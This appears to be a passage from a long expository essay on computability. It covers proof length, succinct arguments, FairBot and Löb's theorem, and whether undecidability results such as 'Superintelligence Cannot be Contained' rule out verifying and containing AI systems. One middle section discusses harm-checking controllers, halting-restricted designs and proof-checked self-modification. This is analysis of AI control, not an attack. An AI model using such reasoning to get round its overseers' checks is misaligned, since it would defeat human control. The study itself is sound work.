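This is a weak limit. With 100 symbols and a run of 10^100 steps, it is 50 characters, and describing the program usually takes more than that. The limit is informative only when the run is far longer than exponential in the size of the initial state. For instance, if programs with initial states of n characters run for 2^(2^n) steps, then for large n some of their results need proofs whose length is roughly proportional to 2^n.

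The record of the run, by contrast, gives a proof at least as long as t. The gap between log t and t is enormous, and most of what people believe about it is conjecture. EXP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in a number of steps at most exponential in the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, where "short" means no longer than some fixed power of the length of the question. If all exponentially long runs had short proofs in this sense, those proofs would serve as certificates, and every question in EXP would be in NP. Almost nobody expects this, but nobody has ruled it out.

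Some exponentially long runs have outcomes with short proofs, even when the runs are less repetitive than the squaring program. One example is a program that checks every text of up to n characters for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, which takes exponentially many steps as n grows. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that, if ZFC is consistent, it can prove for each n that this search will find nothing, with a proof whose length grows only as a power of n. Under the same assumption, ZFC cannot prove the general statement that the search will find nothing for all n.

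These questions about length make sense only for a fixed system and a whole class of runs. For a single run, we could take the result as an axiom and prove it in one line. Even when a short proof exists in a system we already trust, we may not find it. A blind search through all 1,000-character texts, with 100 possible symbols, would have to check 10^2000 texts, which is far more work than carrying out 10^100 steps. The people who worked on five-state machines instead looked for patterns in the early part of the runs and then proved that the patterns continue, which works only if there are patterns to find.

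### Checking a run that somebody else carried out

Cryptographers have invented *succinct arguments*, short messages that let someone who has run a program convince us of its result. For a long run, checking the message takes far less time than repeating the run.

Joe Kilian described a way to do this in 1992. The person who carries out the run, called the prover, writes out the whole record and rewrites it in a redundant code, in which a single wrong step in the record would cause errors throughout the coded text. The prover then sends us a short "fingerprint" of the coded text. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, so the prover can't change the text afterwards. We pick some positions at random, and the prover reveals the symbols there, along with data linking them to the fingerprint. If the prover has cheated, we will almost certainly find an error. In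 1994 Silvio Micali showed how to use the fingerprint to choose the positions, so that the prover can send everything in one message.

The message can be much shorter than t, with a length that grows only as a power of log t. This is possible even though short proofs of arbitrary long runs probably don't exist, because a succinct argument is weaker than a proof. There are more texts than fingerprints, so some texts share a fingerprint, and some messages would convince us of a false result. We rely on the assumption that no prover has enough computing power to find one. A search through all short messages, as in the derivation of the log t limit, would turn up convincing messages for false results as well as true ones. The prover must also carry out the run before it can make an honest message, so these methods spare us from repeating a run, but nobody can use them to learn its result in advance.

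### Programs that prove things about each other

A proof can also give an answer that running the program cannot, because the run never ends. The standard example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player always earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

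Suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's text before choosing. It seems sensible to cooperate with a program that will cooperate. A program could find out whether the other will cooperate by running it, and then copy its choice. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses.

Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that look for proofs instead. The simplest is now known as FairBot:

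```
FairBot(other):
1. Look for a proof that other(FairBot) = "cooperate".
2. If there is one, output "cooperate".
3. If there is none, output "defect".
```

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the two cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which makes it look as if neither can go first. Critch reports that he has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with limited proof length, and that without hints they all got it wrong at first.

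The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □P mean "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, that is, "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it proves P. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. There is a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves that G is equivalent to □G → P. In words, G says "if I have a proof, then P".
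2. Suppose that G has a proof. That proof is a finite text, and Peano arithmetic can verify it step by step, just as it can verify a run, so it also proves □G. From G and □G it gets P. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □G → □P.
3. We assumed that it proves □P → P, so it proves □G → P.
4. But that is what G says, so it proves G.
5. Since G now has a proof, Peano arithmetic proves □G, and with line 3 it proves P.

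Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate. This follows from the code, so Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

If P is instead "0 = 1", then □P → P means that there is no proof of 0 = 1, or equivalently that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's argument also works for ZFC, so the reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate also explains why ZFC cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs for ever.

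FairBot as written is not a real program, because line 3 requires establishing that no proof of any length exists. Critch considers a version that looks only at proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because a proof might exist but be too long, so Critch proves a version that accounts for length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If a system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. This implies that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if k is large enough. We could also learn this by running the programs, since they always stop, but they might have to search through an enormous number of texts to find the proof, which Critch's theorem lets us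 avoid.

To be safe against a program that always defects, FairBot needs a formal system that proves no falsehoods about what programs do. Otherwise, it might find a "proof" that the defector will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explicitly assumes such a system in its derivation. Earlier proposals avoided proofs by having a program cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Critch's result shows that two differently written programs will also cooperate if each is sure to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and both search far enough.

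## Whether undecidability applies to a reasoning system that people design

Engineers can choose a design they understand, so they do not have to deal with every possible program. Even so, several authors have argued from the halting theorem that nobody can establish in advance what a sufficiently advanced AI system will do. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026) argues that any AI system with enough expressive power will behave undecidably. The best-known argument of this kind is about harm.

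### An undecidable question about harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine far more capable than the best human minds. The machine runs a program R on data D describing the state of the world, and acts on the results. To contain it, we would need a controller that prevents R from running on D if this would harm people, and allows it otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm anyone.

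The proof that no such procedure exists follows the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of a false statement. For any program T and input I, we can write this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
1. Run T on I, without access to the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.
```

Line 1 harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I, and the procedure Harm would solve the halting problem.

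This much is correct, and it shows that no procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. To extend the result to a superintelligent program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R must be able to simulate a universal machine, that D can include any input to such a machine, and that R's language has an instruction that harms people. They argue that the program and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex. They also cite Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

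If a machine can run any program, some questions about it are undecidable, but others may be easy, so this ability alone doesn't make harm undecidable. For example, suppose a universal program writes all its results in letters. No procedure can tell, for every input, whether it will ever print "yes", but we know that it will never print the digit 7. For harm to be undecidable, R has to take arbitrary programs from its data and carry out whatever harmful instructions they contain. We would already have enough reason not to build such a machine, because it would harm people on request.

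The standard for the controller is also very high, since it must allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A more cautious controller would block any program that it could not prove harmless. If its proofs were sound, its only mistakes would be blocking harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case we must live with a small but positive error rate. That may be true of both kinds of error combined, but the theorem allows the rate of dangerous errors to be zero.

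They also say, mistakenly, that any procedure for detecting harm would have to simulate R's run. A proof can show what a program does without running it, as with the program that squares 6 over and over.

### One chosen program

A month after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

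Alfonseca and colleagues mention that no one had been able to prove that about 40 five-state Turing machines run forever, and they take this as a sign of how hard containment would be. Volunteers have since settled whether each of these machines halts, without using a universal method.

But a universal program is also a particular program, so the distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is not a complete answer. A designer who chooses a universal program and lets people give it any input has in effect chosen all programs. CSER's argument therefore also depends on its second point, that designers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and a capable system would mostly choose routines that finish and help with the task. Similarly, people could work through any program with pencil and paper, but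 they have reasons for what they choose to do.

CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This seems too optimistic. The six-state machine Antihydra turned up in a list of all machines of that size, without anyone designing it to be difficult, and nobody knows whether it halts. There may be a proof that nobody has found, so Antihydra is not a clear counterexample, but it shows that very hard cases can arise without any effort. CSER regards the complexity of AI systems as a great potential source of risk, and does not claim that they will be easy to predict in practice.

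Alfonseca and colleagues show that there is no universal checker for harm, and CSER is right that people could still design a system they can prove things about. They disagree about whether such a system could be capable enough to be worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under those restrictions. This is an engineering judgement that no theorem supports. To assess it, we need to know what the restrictions are and how much they would limit what the system can do.

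### Programs that always stop

One restriction is to build only systems that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably. But we can start from components proven acceptable and combine them only in ways that keep the result acceptable, to obtain infinitely many systems that we know to be acceptable.

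An ordinary neural network consists of layers of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. It does a fixed amount of work for each input, and adding a layer only increases that amount. If its inputs are L bits long, we could run it on all 2^L of them and have a second program check each output. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, though the check would take far too long for any useful L.

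A less demanding method is to run the judge on each of the network's outputs and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system never gives an output that the judge would reject, no matter what the network does. The checks take some computing time, and the default answer may be useless. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that prevented all harm to people would have to predict each output's effects in the world, which we cannot work out from the program alone.

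Another difficulty is that a system might never stop. A language model writes text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so operators set a maximum length. But an agent that uses the model acts, checks the result and acts again, and it can repeat this forever even though each text is short. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The system then cannot do anything that takes more steps, and they acknowledge that this reduces its capabilities.

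They also say that once halting is decidable, other properties are decidable too. This is true only if the inputs have a maximum length. Here is a program that stops on every input:

```
1. Read a number n.
2. Run program T for n steps, or until it stops.
3. If T has stopped, print "harm". Otherwise print "fine".
```

Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and prints "harm" if T has stopped by then. Every run of this program is finite, and it prints "harm" for some n exactly when T stops. A general method for deciding whether such programs are safe on all inputs would therefore solve the halting problem. Because these programs always halt, we can still find out what one does on any single input by running it.

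### Machines with finite memory

Every real computer has finite memory, so in a sense the halting problem does not apply to it. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If it receives no outside input, then within 2^n steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and start repeating itself. We can answer every question about its future by following it until then. We can also find its settled conclusion by checking whether the displayed answer changes during the cycle.

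Melo and colleagues write that one would need a much bigger computer to ascertain a property of a smaller one, but checking a single run of a machine with n bits of memory takes only about 2n bits, enough for a copy of the machine and a counter. The main obstacle is the time the check could take. A memory of 300 bits holds fewer than 40 characters of text, yet it has about 2 × 10^90 states. Going through them all at 10^18 steps per second would take about 6 × 10^64 years.

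Melo and colleagues recognise this and propose that a system should be certain to finish within about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. At the same speed, 2^80 steps would take two weeks. They also want the system to have only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one carefully.

If the machine does receive signals from outside, its present state alone no longer determines the next one. We can still search the 2^n states to find every state it could reach under some sequence of signals. The search doesn't cover the whole system if the machine can write notes on paper or in outside files and read them later, because its total memory is then larger than n bits.

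The figure of 2^n is a worst case. A 300-bit counter that goes up by 1 at each step passes through all of its roughly 2 × 10^90 states, but anyone can work out its value at any step without running it. The proofs about five-state machines likewise covered huge sets of situations at once. Whether we can prove such things about a useful program depends largely on whether its programmers wrote it to make those proofs possible.

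### Software built together with its proof

The two best-known examples are seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. This implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it finishes. Isabelle, a program for checking formal proofs, checked the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools.

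Much of the proof consists of *invariants*, statements that are true at the start and stay true after every operation. The sets of situations that a five-state machine cannot leave work the same way. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware works as described, the compiler translates the C code correctly, and the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly are correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Another proof showed that no program running on seL4 can alter data it has no permission to alter.

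Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. They proved in Coq that if the rules of C define what a program does, any translation CompCert produces does the same thing. The proof assumes that their formal descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate, and it leaves out some components, such as the assembler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

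People can run any program on seL4 or translate any program with CompCert, and no procedure can decide which of these programs will stop. The proofs about seL4 and CompCert avoid this problem because they only concern what is true whatever those programs do. A system can therefore have provable safety properties even if it can run arbitrary programs, the ability central to the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues.

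People can prove only the properties they can state precisely. "No program changes data without permission" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "no human comes to harm". Programmers also wrote seL4 to be easy to reason about. The billions of numbers in a large neural network instead come from training, which doesn't explain why they work.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

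A proof about a program may no longer apply after the program changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this defeats Melo and colleagues' proposal. Any one fixed finite system is decidable, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which statements are true of *all* finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee that covers whichever finite system it becomes.

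A self-modifying program is still deterministic. Its code is part of its state, so the first version and the rule for rewriting it determine all later versions. If it runs on a machine with n bits of memory, it still has at most 2^n states.

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem is about a rule that turns any program into a new version. Let P be a property, such as giving an answer to every input. If the rule meets certain conditions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the old and new versions either both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem, because whether the two versions match in this way is itself a property of what a program computes.

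One of Gumbau Mezquita's two conclusions is that no procedure can tell whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. The theorem does not imply this, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, P is the property of answering every input, and the rule makes a program answer only the input 0. Every program that had P loses it, so if we know that a program is safe now, we also know that its next version will not be. The only thing we cannot decide is which programs had P to begin with.

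The other conclusion is that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This is false. Consider the following rule, which meets all the conditions of the theorem:

```
New version, on input y:
1. Run the old version on 0 and on y.
2. If the two answers are the same number, output that number plus 1.
3. If they differ, loop for ever.
```

A program that answers every input keeps this property only if it gives the same answer each time, and no procedure can decide which programs do. So the first conclusion is true for this rule. But suppose the first version of a system always answers 0, the next always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. The answer changes with every version, but a two-line proof by induction shows that every version answers every input.

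Designers can also limit which changes the system may make, so that they don't need a procedure that can judge arbitrary changes. They could let it propose a new version with a formal proof that the version has P, and have a small, fixed checker install the new version only if the proof is correct. If the first version has P, and the formal system proves no falsehoods about programs, every later version also has P.

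Gumbau Mezquita objects to this option because the checker would reject safe changes whose proofs are too complex, and the system would have to stop and wait during each check. These drawbacks limit what the system can do, but they don't make it less safe. Another option is to allow only a short list of changes, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply in that case.

A system that may also replace its checker faces a harder problem. Before installing a successor that relies on proofs in the same formal system, it would ideally prove that everything this formal system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. A fixed checker avoids this problem because the people who build the system decide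 once, from outside, to trust the formal system.

### Whether autonomy requires universality

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that every autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its behaviour, and argues that designers cannot avoid this by building an autonomous system that is not universal.

A thermostat can meet the definition of autonomy, though nothing about it is undecidable. The definition requires a system to have internal states that its immediate inputs do not completely determine, to act partly from its own internal logic, and to be able to read and change its environment. A thermostat meets these conditions if it waits ten minutes after switching the heating off before it will switch it on again, because it keeps track of time, acts partly on that basis, and both measures and changes the room's temperature.

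The theorem also requires the system to aim to achieve arbitrary goals. The proof pairs the states of a universal Turing machine with states of the system, chooses the system's rules to match, and uses the environment as the tape. This shows that one could build a system that is both autonomous in this sense and universal, but not that all autonomous systems are universal, since their rules may be quite different. The universality also depends heavily on the tape. One universal Turing machine has only 15 internal states, so four bits of memory inside the system are enough if the environment supplies unlimited and perfectly reliable storage.

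Azadi also argues by contradiction, using the lemma that every behavioural property of a system weaker than a universal machine is decidable. The lemma is false for *linear bounded automata*, which are Turing machines whose heads may not leave the part of the tape that holds the input. Azadi argues only that we can decide whether such a machine stops on a given input, which is true because it has only finitely many possible situations on that input. But no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts at least one input.

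For any program T and input x, we can build a linear bounded automaton that reads a text and accepts it if and only if the text is a correct record of T's run on x from the initial state to the final one. The automaton can check the record using only the tape that the record occupies. It therefore accepts some text exactly when T stops on x. So no procedure can decide, for every linear bounded automaton, whether it accepts anything.

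Designers therefore gain less than they might expect by avoiding universality. They can settle what a weaker system does with a given input, but what it does with all inputs may remain undecidable. (Azadi also says that AI systems cannot have genuine autonomy, although nothing in the definition excludes them.)

### Whether language models are universal

A language model reads a text and computes which *token*, a word or part of a word, should come next. It is deterministic if it always takes the most likely token or uses a random number generator with a known seed. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*, so it is not universal on its own. Whether the whole system is universal depends on what happens to text that no longer fits in the context window.

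*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed how a model can work with a text of any length. The model reads the beginning of the text, adds its output to the end, moves one token forward and repeats, so the text works like a queue. If the model adds exactly one token each time, the queue never grows, and the system can do what a linear bounded automaton can do. If it can sometimes add two, the queue can grow without limit, and the system can simulate any Turing machine.

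They translated the 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules for such a queue and wrote one prompt telling Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply them. The model applied every rule correctly, so they concluded that it is a general-purpose computer. But a printed table of the rules could have replaced the model. As with Azadi's environment, the unlimited memory was outside the model.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between a single fixed model, like those people use, and a series of ever larger models for ever longer inputs. Many proofs that language models are universal concern the series. For example, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that models with a large enough context window can compute what a Turing machine can compute with a corresponding amount of tape, but the window has to grow with the task. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*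 (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves universality for models that write out intermediate steps. Proofs of this kind usually assume that the model can look back at all the text it has written, however long.

For a fixed model, whether undecidability applies depends on how the surrounding software manages the text. If the software replaces older text with a summary whenever the window is full, the system has a constant amount of memory and is a very large finite machine. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million, there are 10^5,000,000 possible contents. If the software uses a queue that never grows, the system's memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the model can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model, provided that the computer running Python has unlimited memory. Cui and colleagues note that the model then contributes nothing to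 the result.

Some properties of a model can be established without running it on every input. Modern language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that relates each token to others in the text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers that read a text once and answer yes or no. If a transformer's internal numbers have a fixed number of digits, it is decidable whether any text makes it answer yes, but in the worst case the time needed probably grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. Small transformers can count up to numbers like 2^(2^N), where N grows with their size, so the shortest text that one of them accepts can be about that long.

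Without such limits, the question can become undecidable. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that Sälzer and colleagues proved this for two-layer transformers that read texts of any length, but left the one-layer case open. According to the same paper, if inputs have a maximum length, the question of whether a two-layer transformer avoids a certain output on all of them is decidable but "co-NP-complete". If somebody finds an input that leads to the forbidden output, we can check this quickly, but no known method can always rule out such inputs without an exponentially long search.

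Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that undecidability results describe the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. These results also concern all inputs at once. A deterministic language model with a maximum answer length is certain to finish when given a single question, so we can find out its conclusion by running it.

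## Whether the result can be had faster than by running the program

To know a program's conclusion before the program produces it, we need a shortcut that skips most of its steps. A faster computer is not a shortcut, because it carries out all the same steps.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that the results of many processes can't be found faster than by running them. He calls these processes *computationally irreducible*. The idea is easy to grasp but hard to define, and nobody has yet proven that it holds for any specific process that interests people.

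### What "irreducible" means

According to *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023), Wolfram originally defined a process as irreducible if the only way to know step n is to go through all the earlier steps first. Zwirn and Delahaye object that this is too strict. Suppose a process produces rows of black and white cells. We could write a program that works with the colours swapped throughout and swaps them back at the end. It would find the nth row without producing any of the earlier ones, so the process would not be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, even though the program saved no work. Since we can disguise any process in a similar way, hardly anything would meet the definition.

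Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for disguises that are quick to remove. In Zwirn's later version, let T(n) be the time that the fastest program takes to find the nth state. A process is irreducible if every program that finds the nth state, for every n, has to write down something for each earlier step i from which one fixed program can recover the ith state in a time at most proportional to T(i)/i. (The first version set a tighter limit, which did not leave enough time to swap every cell in a row.)

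If a process is irreducible in this sense, no program can find its nth state faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that finds the nth state can be modified to pause at each earlier step and recover the true state. The pauses take a total time at most proportional to T(n), so they slow the program by at most a constant factor. The modified program writes out all the states in order, so it cannot be faster than the best step-by-step simulation.

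Even if no method is faster than running the program, it may still be possible to get the result without following the program's steps. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, notes that another route to the nth state might take just as long without passing through anything like the earlier states. Such a route would not help someone who wants the result early.

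Like the idea of a shortcut, these definitions apply only to whole sequences, not to results that somebody already has. Wolfram has published the first billion values of a sequence that he suspects is irreducible, and a program that contains this table can look up any of them immediately. The definitions also ignore constant factors. A program that handles ten cells at a time, using a table of what each group of ten will do, may be several times faster, but its work still grows with n in the same way. So a particular result of an irreducible process may still be available faster than by running the process.

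Zwirn and Delahaye list some functions that might be irreducible, but at least two of them have shortcuts. One is 2^n, written in decimal. We can square 2^25 to get 2^50, then square that to get 2^100, skipping most of the powers in between. (Zwirn makes the same point about 3^n in the 2013 paper.) Another is the nth prime number. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a large number without finding them all, and this also gives a faster way to find the nth prime. Their other candidates, such as the two cellular automata discussed below, may be better, but Zwirn wrote in 2023 that proving that any irreducible function exists was still an open problem.

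### No shortcut for every program

We do know that no method can greatly speed up all programs. This follows from the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, and which also limits how short the proofs about long runs can be. It implies, for example, that there are yes-or-no questions that a program can answer within 3^n steps, where n is the length of the question, but that no program can always answer within 2^n steps. The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit:

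```
D(p):
1. Let n be the length of the text p.
2. Run program p on its own text for at most 2^n steps.
3. If it has answered "yes", answer "no". Otherwise answer "yes".
```

D needs some extra time to keep track of p and count its steps, but for long texts the total stays below 3^n. Suppose that some program p always gave the same answers as D, and took at most 2^n steps. If we ran both on p's text, p would answer within the limit and D would give the opposite answer, which contradicts our assumption. (If p is fast enough only on long texts, we can add comments to p until it is long.)

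Now suppose that a method could find the result of any run of t steps in about √t steps. D takes at most 3^n steps, so the method would give D's answers in about √(3^n) steps, or roughly 1.73^n. This is less than 2^n, which the theorem rules out. A universal program can run D, so no such method exists for universal programs either. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude from a more careful version that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than about the square of the logarithm of its running time. (Seth Lloyd has applied the same theorem to programs that try to foresee their own decisions.)

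The theorem would be true even if nearly all runs had a shortcut, so it does not show that any particular run lacks one. A universal program can run a simple counter, or the program that squares 6 over and over, and we can still say what either will do. To show that a specific process has no shortcut, we would have to prove that every possible method of finding its result is slow. Wolfram (2019) says in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that almost all the explicit lower bounds on running time that mathematicians have proven are little more than the time it takes to read the input.

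### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Of two very simple programs, one has a shortcut and the other has none that anybody knows. Both are *elementary cellular automata*, which start with an endless row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and work out each new row from the one above. A cell's new colour depends only on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

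Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, but reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. Starting from one black cell, they produce these rows:

```
Row      Rule 90       Rule 30
 0          1             1
 1         101           111
 2        10001         11001
 3       1010101       1101111
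 4      100000001     110010001
```

Rule 90's rows come from Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Row 3 of the triangle is 1, 3, 3, 1. Writing 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even number, with a 0 between neighbours, gives 1010101. The kth number in row n, counting from zero, is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". We can quickly test whether it is odd by writing n and k in binary and checking whether n has a 1 everywhere that k has one.

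With this test we can find the color of any cell in row 1,000,000 by hand. In binary, 1,000,000 has seven 1s, one of which stands for 64. So the number with k = 64 is odd, and the cell 128 places to the right of the row's left edge is black. Simulating the program up to that row would take about 10^12 cell updates.

Rule 90 has a shortcut for other starting rows too. A cell's new value is the sum of its two neighbours' values, ignoring multiples of 2. After two steps, it is the sum of the cells two places to the left and right, plus twice the cell's original value, which we can ignore because it is even. Two steps therefore have the same effect as one step with neighbours two places away. Four steps have the same effect as one step with neighbours four places away, and the same pattern holds for every power of 2. To go 13 steps forward, we can jump 8, then 4, then 1.

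This doesn't work for Rule 30. If p, q and r are the values of the left, middle and right cells, the new value is p + q + r + qr, again ignoring multiples of 2. Wolfram points out that without the product qr this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. But a product does not always prevent a shortcut. Rule 22 adds pqr instead of qr, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a formula for every row it produces from one black cell. For example, row 1,000,000 has 128 black cells.

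Parts of Rule 30's pattern also have shortcuts. At any fixed distance from the right edge, the cells' colours repeat down the rows. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, finds that the eighth cell from the right, counting the edge cell as the first, repeats every 32 rows. Since 10^30 is a multiple of 32, this cell has the same colour in row 10^30 as in row 0, which is white.

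The centre column is harder because it moves one place further from the edge with each row. Nersissian proves that the repeating patterns get longer without limit further from the edge, and warns that the time to use a formula does not include the time to find it. Even the lengths of these patterns seem hard to predict. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, gives 41 terms of a sequence that determines the lengths, found by computing the 121 rightmost diagonals as far as row 2^40. Nobody had even conjectured a way to get the nth term in less than exponential time.

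The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is black and 0 is white. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about it: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, and the column has not begun to repeat.

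The third question is about shortcuts, but even a "yes" would not rule them out. Direct simulation updates about n² cells, so a method that took about n steps would be much faster. Wolfram expects that someone could reduce the effort below n².

If the centre column eventually repeats, it has a shortcut, because a program could store the repeating part. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can become periodic, but this could still be the centre one. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, argues that no column can become constant. For the centre to stay white forever, every second cell to its left would have to be black beyond some point, but a run that starts from one black cell never has infinitely many black cells. Condrey leaves open whether the column could repeat with a period of two or more. Even a proof that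 it never repeats would not rule out a shortcut. A column next to the centre of Rule 150's pattern never repeats, yet we can find its nth cell by checking whether n in binary ends in an odd number of zeros.

### What universality implies

Matthew Cook proved that another elementary automaton, Rule 110, is universal, but universality alone does not prove that an automaton has no shortcut. *Conway's game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) argues that the only way to find generation 10,000 of the Game of Life, a universal automaton on a two-dimensional grid, is to work through all the generations before it.

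For many starting patterns in the Game of Life, the result can be found faster than by running the program. A *glider*, a group of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four generations, so if it is alone on the grid, it will have moved 2,500 squares by generation 10,000. In 1984 Bill Gosper described a program that stores what recurring blocks of cells turn into, which lets it skip many generations at a time in orderly patterns. The Game of Life is universal, which means that for any given computation, some starting pattern carries it out. Wolfram notes that universality implies nothing about what happens from a particular start, or about how long a particular result takes to compute.

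In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a stronger result about Rule 110, that predicting it is *P-complete*. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. "Will this cell be black after t steps from this row?" is in P if the row has about t cells, because we can answer it by running the automaton. The question is P-complete because every other question in P translates easily into it.

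P-completeness matters if we have many processors. With one for each cell, we can carry out t steps of Rule 110 in time proportional to t. If a reasonable number of processors could do it in time that grows only as a power of log t, they could answer every question in P that quickly. Most experts believe this is impossible, because some problems seem to require steps done one after another, but nobody has proven it. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a smaller saving, such as from t to √t. And it concerns all starting rows together, so some of them may still be easy.

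### Shortcuts that depend on a secret

A shortcut may also be available only to some people. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used such a shortcut in 1996 to design *time-lock puzzles*, which are meant to keep a message secret for a chosen length of time. Solving one means repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the *modulus*. The final remainder is the key to the message.

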